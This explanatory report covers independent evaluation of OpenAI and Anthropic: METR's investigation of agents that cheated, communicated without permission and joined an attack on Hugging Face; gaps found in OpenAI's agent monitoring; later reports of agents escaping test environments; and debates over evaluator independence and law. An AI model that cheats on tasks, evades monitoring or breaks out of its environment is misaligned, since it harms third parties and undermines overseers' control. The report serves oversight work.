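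The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that METR could not use. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. METR could read what the agents had done but could not run experiments. It thought that impossible tasks had contributed to the behaviour, because agents that could not succeed honestly looked for ways to cheat. The obvious test would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated.

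#### Who controlled the text

METR could freely describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. For example, METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing important to METR's conclusions is missing.

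OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. The researchers wrote that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. METR published its 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account. METR had not seen that account in advance and could not vouch for it.

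Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the short visits and reliance on AI agents, and judged the study incomplete. Other critics argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can redact it and refuse to invite its writers back.

The criticism that the investigation was incomplete is fair, and METR made most of it first. The criticism that it lacked independence is partly fair. OpenAI let METR publish findings that embarrassed it, and METR made a statement about the redactions that readers can hold it to. But OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions with METR, and these limits mattered more than the redactions. The July 13 cut-off makes sense for studying the attack on Hugging Face, which ended that day. But it also kept METR from examining the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which may be better evidence of how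 well OpenAI can control its agents. Because safeguards were out of scope, METR also could not explain why OpenAI had failed to notice the attack.

### Three weeks with the monitoring system

METR and Redwood were already looking at some of OpenAI's safeguards under a separate arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* says the aims were to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and to check whether agents could in principle disable or bypass the monitoring. The exercise was also a trial run for giving outsiders deep access to a company's systems.

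The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They used OpenAI devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. They also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, so as much as a quarter was outside the system. A monitor can examine an action and still miss a problem, so even at the upper figure the system would not necessarily catch 94% of misbehaviour.

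OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but readers cannot judge how much those findings mattered. In the Hugging Face report, METR could at least tell readers how much the redacted findings mattered.

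UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood said they had never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. The details of the weaknesses had to stay secret, but the reviewers could have disclosed the number of serious vulnerabilities, or whether the redactions affected their conclusions, without helping an attacker. Both organizations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

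OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified this. Checking would have been fairly easy, and might have taken only a short return visit, because they already knew how to demonstrate each fault. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so by October the findings described a version that was three months old.

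### Four agreements in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, these include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers and engineers.

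METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits on access and resources, and will be able to sample checkpoints, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

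Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site examining the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a trained model is well aligned. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking as examples of what those tests should detect. Examining the tests is useful because a good score on a poor test can support a false safety claim. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

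Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is further from an audit than the other three.

Apollo Research has the longest engagement of those with a stated length, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

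- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is close to the structure of Anthropic's sabotage report, with an outsider testing each step. Apollo plans to publish two reports describing its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

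### What Apollo can publish

Under its published terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The two reasons can be hard to separate, since a description of a failed safeguard is likely to be both confidential and unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which the reviewers in the summer pilot could not do.

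Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can report it. If OpenAI declines but the monitoring records contain a week-long gap, Apollo can report the gap, subject to the rules on redaction. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can't tell readers about the missing week, but it can say that it asked for an attestation, did not get one, and is less sure about the monitoring as a result.

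The rule has some merit, because an engineer may be wrong or repeating a rumour, and a company's formal statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But evaluators interview staff largely to learn things that nobody wrote down. Apollo can't establish those things independently, so OpenAI in effect decides whether the public learns about them.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under these terms, an employee worried about a safeguard can't raise the concern with Apollo in private.

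### The four engagements compared

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Summer pilot | November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from agents used inside four companies | Seven questions about one incident | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | A different subject for each of four assessors |
| Duration | One-month assessment window | Six days on site | Three weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
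| Access | The best internal models, their raw reasoning and company information | About 1,300 transcripts, the message archive and nine OpenAI researchers, but not the main model | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication terms | No company approval of the public text. Companies could redact their own information or leave silently. | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms. METR could say whether redactions mattered. | A broad summary only. Reviewers could not disclose redactions. | They vary. Apollo can explain the effect of redactions. |
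| Main conclusion | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not a robust one. | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. | The monitoring had several new vulnerabilities. | None as of early December 2026 |
| Not checked | Some company statements about training | Causes in training, OpenAI's safeguards, and events after July 13 | OpenAI's fixes | Whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures |

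The embedded reviewers saw more of OpenAI than METR had in the spring, but had less freedom to publish. Apollo's assessment is the closest in length to an AAL-2 audit, the second of Brundage and colleagues' levels, but it would need broader access to records and staff to qualify.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. One is Mikita Balesni, who was among the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. He said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

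Employees' access is also limited. OpenAI's researchers could not use the model behind most of the July attack, so employee-level access would not have let METR use it either. Giving assessors only selected models is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise. METR's standard, published in October, is that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's list of resources partly meets this standard.

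The critics are right about the restrictions on communication, which are much harder to reconcile with the pledge. Employees can normally talk to a colleague without asking for approval, and they can read internal discussions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack. The critics are also right that employees stay longer than six weeks.

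Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, gave one of the company's several reasons for the terms: the assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but it does not address the question Altman's promise raised. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Outsiders can hardly check this, so it is one of the best uses of an evaluator working inside the company.

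Security is a stronger reason, since METR also works with several of OpenAI's rivals. However, Anthropic handled this differently in October, when it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model design. That protects particular secrets, whereas OpenAI's list of approved staff restricts unlisted employees on every subject. Anthropic's rule is riskier in one respect, because it relies on each employee to recognise a secret during a conversation. The arrangement is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

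OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The lack of standards explains why the two sides had to negotiate details such as attestations. But it is a poor excuse for the gap in access, because Altman himself had used an employee's access as the standard.

The view that November was a first phase is more persuasive. OpenAI has extended access before when an evaluator showed that more was needed, letting the Hugging Face investigation grow from two days to six and from about 80 transcripts to about 1,300. Companies also have practical reasons to begin with small pilots. But OpenAI has given no date for employee-level access. When it announced the agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord (the September pledge on outside assessment) and did not mention Altman's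 promise. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has not kept that promise, but it still could.

OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, covering more models and including information on how test results affect release decisions. That would bring an embedded evaluator closer to checking what OpenAI's managers did with the evidence, if Transluce can speak to the people who made the decisions and publish what it learns.

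## Who pays the evaluator, and who controls what is published

A developer that hands over complete and accurate records can still influence the result of an outside check, often without meaning to mislead. It can choose and pay the evaluator, set the scope of the work, and review the report before publication.

The choice of evaluator matters because some investigate more thoroughly and write more bluntly than others. If a company picks the gentlest of five candidates, the other four will learn that being gentle helps win work. A company may also want a say in which individuals do the evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams it invited in November.

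A developer can reward an evaluator with more than a fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists repeated contracts with a single company, shares in the developer, bonuses linked to its performance and the prospect of a job there. Access is valuable too, because an evaluator that loses it may have nothing to evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

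The scope of an evaluation determines which problems the evaluator can find, so even an accurate report can miss the worst one. OpenAI's July 13 cut-off, for example, kept METR from examining the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

### The publication talks of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators then told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

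Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to these sources. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of them. Reuters reported no similar change at OpenAI.

The parties also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect secrets but leave each evaluator dependent on one developer for access.

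Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

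Neither reply really contradicts the sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wants approval in some cases, and OpenAI's wording leaves room for control over part of a report. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. If a contract treats all of that as confidential, the evaluator needs the company's consent to publish almost any finding, even if the contract never mentions approval of the text.

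Anthropic announced more detailed terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report. |
| Second | More information | No approval needed. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public. |
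| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier. |

METR is in the third tier, with six people at Anthropic. This is a big improvement on Anthropic's veto over METR's May review. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has only first-tier access. It is checking the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said that after this work it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

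Trying out a new evaluator on a small job is sensible, because Anthropic can't yet know how well the evaluator protects secrets. But the arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is assessing. Anthropic could reduce the pressure on SecureBio by publishing the conditions for getting larger jobs in advance and basing them on security and competence, not on the evaluator's conclusions.

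### Four kinds of control over a report

People often use "review" to mean several different powers. Suppose an evaluator attacks a developer's monitoring system 100 times and the system misses 30 attacks.

| Developer's power | What might happen to this finding | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting factual errors | The developer shows that the logs contain 28 misses. The evaluator checks and changes the number. | Almost everything, because the evaluator decides whether to accept the correction. |
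| Redacting secrets | The developer removes the description of how the attacks worked. | The result and the conclusion, though not all the evidence. Readers can judge the gap better if the evaluator says how much it matters. |
| Approving the text | The developer won't agree to publication until "missed 30" becomes "caught most attacks". | The published statements are probably true, but a mild tone or a missing topic means little. |
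| Veto | The developer blocks the report. | Nothing, unless readers know that a review took place. Even then, they can only guess why no report appeared. |

A veto also makes the published reports misleading as a group, even if each one is accurate. If evaluators complete 20 reviews, of which 6 are unfavourable, and developers block 4 of those 6, the public sees 16 reports, of which 2 are unfavourable. The share of unfavourable reviews appears to be 12.5%, but it is really 30%.

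A developer should have the chance to correct errors, but that discussion can turn into a negotiation over emphasis. This partly happened when METR changed the structure and tone of its Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. An evaluator could avoid much of this by asking for corrections in writing and publishing the ones it rejects.

Redaction is harder to limit because a trade secret can also be safety evidence. A model's architecture (the design of its internal calculations) is an obvious trade secret, but some architectures make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic says architecture is one of the subjects that METR can't normally see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides whether the stakes are high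 enough to share them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. This is a partial remedy because the public would still not see the evidence, but the company's managers could no longer be the only people who had seen it.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money is for building capacity in the field and is not simply Accenture's fee. Neither company has said how much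 Accenture will receive for evaluating Claude.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

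Accenture sells services based on the product it will evaluate. A damaging report could reduce its own sales, even if another source paid for the evaluation. Accenture does have a reason to be honest, because its clients would be angry to learn that it had recommended an unsafe model. But clients would have to learn of the problem first, while lost sales would follow soon after a bad report.

Anthropic said it was funding Accenture's evaluations directly because the work was important and urgent and no settled funding system existed. It also said that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which it also proposed in June, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators and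 Accenture can work for other developers.

Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator directly for a while, but it does not explain why the first one had to be a major business partner. The best explanation may be Accenture's size, since it can supply far more people than a non-profit such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026).

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, published an open letter on the day of the announcement. By mid-October, it had more than 200 signatures. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator's independence:

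- No frontier AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

The letter also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The word "other" in the second condition seems to let a developer pay for the evaluation itself. Anthropic's direct funding is therefore compatible with the letter, but Accenture's consulting business is not. Accenture appears to meet the first condition, because nothing the companies have announced suggests that its pay depends on its findings, though the contract is not public.

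In October, Anthropic set its own requirements for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it might pass this test but fail the letter's stricter one. A company can have a conflict of interest without being dependent, because it has reason to protect a profitable partnership even if it could survive without it.

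### The criticism of METR

METR does not sell consulting services, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports.

METR's website lists foundations, individual donors and Britain's AISI among its supporters. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. It promises that the relevant report will disclose any conflict of interest it has not been able to remove.

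METR's funding statement answers the claim that Anthropic or its staff fund METR. It is a weaker answer to the concern about investors, because it doesn't mention donors who own shares in a developer. It also can't rule out the influence of friendships and shared opinions, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR's public review criticised Anthropic's staff survey and reasoning, which is some evidence that METR doesn't favour the company. However, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so the published record may be incomplete.

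METR has enough funding to risk upsetting a developer. In August, it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but fear of discouraging future invitations still affected its drafting.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

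OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

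The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

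In their letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and then told an executive.

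The public can't tell who is right, because neither side has said exactly what information was involved. The two accounts are also partly compatible, since an employee can have permission to talk to METR and still reveal something the permission doesn't cover. If OpenAI's policies were as clear as it says, it could publish the relevant rule without discussing anyone's case.

The effect on evaluators is the same whoever is right. If employees don't know which disclosures could get them fired, the cautious ones will say very little, and an evaluator can't tell whether an engineer has nothing to report or is afraid to speak. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but it restricted which of its employees Apollo could speak to.

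METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Adding a written list of forbidden subjects and a promise not to punish honest mistakes would protect most secrets without making every conversation a risk. An employee could still leak something, but the company would have a much stronger case for dismissal.

### Evidence from auditors whom their clients pay

Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before the company collapsed in the early 2000s. The case resembles Accenture's position more than METR's, but one scandal isn't enough to tell how often auditors go wrong or what would prevent it.

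The best evidence on both questions comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

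The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

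Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The more accurate audits also led factories to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

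The basic incentive is similar in AI, because a developer can replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, as a factory could with its auditor. The rechecks would also work well for test scores. If an overseer reran a random 20% of an evaluator's tests, an evaluator that had misreported ten results would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them rechecked.

The size of the effect in Gujarat can't be assumed for AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants that had legal limits, and another team could repeat the measurements the same week. There is no agreed limit for "very low" sabotage risk, and a second evaluator might honestly reach a different view. Random assignment also works best when there are many competent auditors to choose from, but only a few organisations can investigate a frontier model. Above all, the factories had to be audited, while an AI developer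 can usually decline an audit. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.

The experiment also can't show how much central payment would achieve alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and rechecks. An AI company that paid into a pool but still picked its own evaluator would be copying only part of the system that worked.

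### Pools, licences and an auditor of auditors

Pooled funding has a precedent in boiler inspection. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. Because it also insured the boilers, a careless inspection could cost it money. AI evaluators have no such financial stake in being right, though an insurer that covered a developer's losses would have one.

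A pool for AI could collect a fee from every large developer and let an independent board assign the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so two audits a year for each of six developers would cost at least $12 million annually. Even several times that would be small compared with the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest over five years.

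Deciding who runs the pool is the difficult part. If the developers that pay for it also appoint its board, they will keep their influence through the board. Government money avoids that problem but brings political pressure, as AISI found when the White House asked companies to keep new models from it. METR's experience shows that an evaluator with independent money may still have to accept a developer's terms on scope and publication.

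Accreditation addresses competence more than money. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist endorsements. They also propose mandatory disclosure of evaluators' financial relationships, standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could gain business from more auditing, but most of these rules would restrict evaluators too.

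Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the few qualified people. Much of the expertise comes from AI companies, whose former employees may hold shares that they can't yet sell. A two-year waiting period would keep some of them out while their knowledge is most useful. For the next few years, it may be better to let them evaluate companies other than their former employers.

The policy non-profit Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations, which would test whether developers meet set safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators could otherwise start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. Licensing helps only if governments are willing to revoke licences. Fathom also proposes a marketplace, so developers would presumably still choose among the licensed organisations, and the most lenient could attract the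 most business.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat part of an audit and compare the results, as the independent teams did in Gujarat.

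This looks like the most useful of the three reforms because it can catch poor work whoever paid for it. An overseer could begin by rerunning tests, since errors in scores are the easiest to prove, and by banning evaluators from doing other business with the companies they assess. It would need the same access to models and records as the original evaluator, so developers would have to give that access to one more organisation.

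Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't choose them, stop paying them or end their visit because it dislikes their questions. AI developers can still do most of these things with the evaluators they invite.

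## What the law can compel

A developer can refuse an evaluator access or limit what the evaluator sees, but it has less choice when a government asks. Three legal powers matter in a dispute over a claim: the power to demand information or access, to require an updated report, and to punish a false statement. Different bodies hold these powers, and outside critics can start very few of these legal processes on their own.

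| Power | Who can use it | What an outside critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information or access | The European Commission, US state attorneys general, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and anyone already in a lawsuit with the developer | Send evidence to a regulator, or sue and ask the court for documents |
| Require an updated report | Mainly the European Commission. A US court can also order changes at the end of a case. | Publish the error and tell the regulator |
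| Punish a false statement | State attorneys general, the FTC and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The European Commission can fine a developer for misleading it. | Complain. Investors and some customers can sue over their own losses. |

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. An investigation could go like this:

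1. The Commission asks the developer for documents or other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
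4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also impose these fines on a developer that refuses access or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A false answer to the Commission is therefore much riskier than a false claim in a launch post, which the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't directly punish, though national consumer law might cover it.

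Only the Commission can open a case of this kind. Its panel of scientific experts can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint against the developer. Other critics can write to the Commission, but they have no right to make it act or to see what it learns.

### The Code of Practice on evaluators and updates

The Act states a developer's duties in general terms. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes in detail how a developer can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

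Under the Code, a developer of one of the most advanced models must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each serious risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators qualify if they know the subject, have experience testing models, can keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

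The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model. But OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to use, since both already work with METR.

The Code also covers testing after release. Developers must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including the chain of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for models similar to safe ones. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' data alone. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. On paper, this gives evaluators more protection than METR had in May, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review altogether.

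The Code's rules on updates come closest to a legal duty to correct a safety claim. Before release, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, such as from further training or new tools
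- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to real use, or that the assessment was materially inaccurate for some other reason.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or the model is similar to safe ones. Each update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

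METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows where the threshold for an update might lie. Correcting the miscounted answer would probably not trigger one, because the argument would stay about as strong. METR's objection to the answer options is more serious, but Anthropic could reply that other evidence still made the risk acceptable, which was also METR's view.

A critic who prompts an update may also see little or none of it. The full report goes to the AI Office. The developer has to publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

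### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission has so far used only the first of its powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent each company two requests for information about incidents in which its AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

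On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some news reports had called the October requests an investigation, but at the time of writing the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or fined anyone.

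The companies have a plausible legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them as well as from selling them. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This distinction is sensible, but Punto Informatico expected it to lead to the first court fights over the Act.

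### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments that says how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

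*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) forbids a developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks, which is the kind of claim outsiders find hardest to check.

The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The ban would not normally cover an inflated mathematics score or most other disputed capability claims. It also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can probably claim good faith more easily before a critic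 has pointed out the mistake than afterwards, so a clear, dated letter to the developer could matter later even if the developer ignores it.

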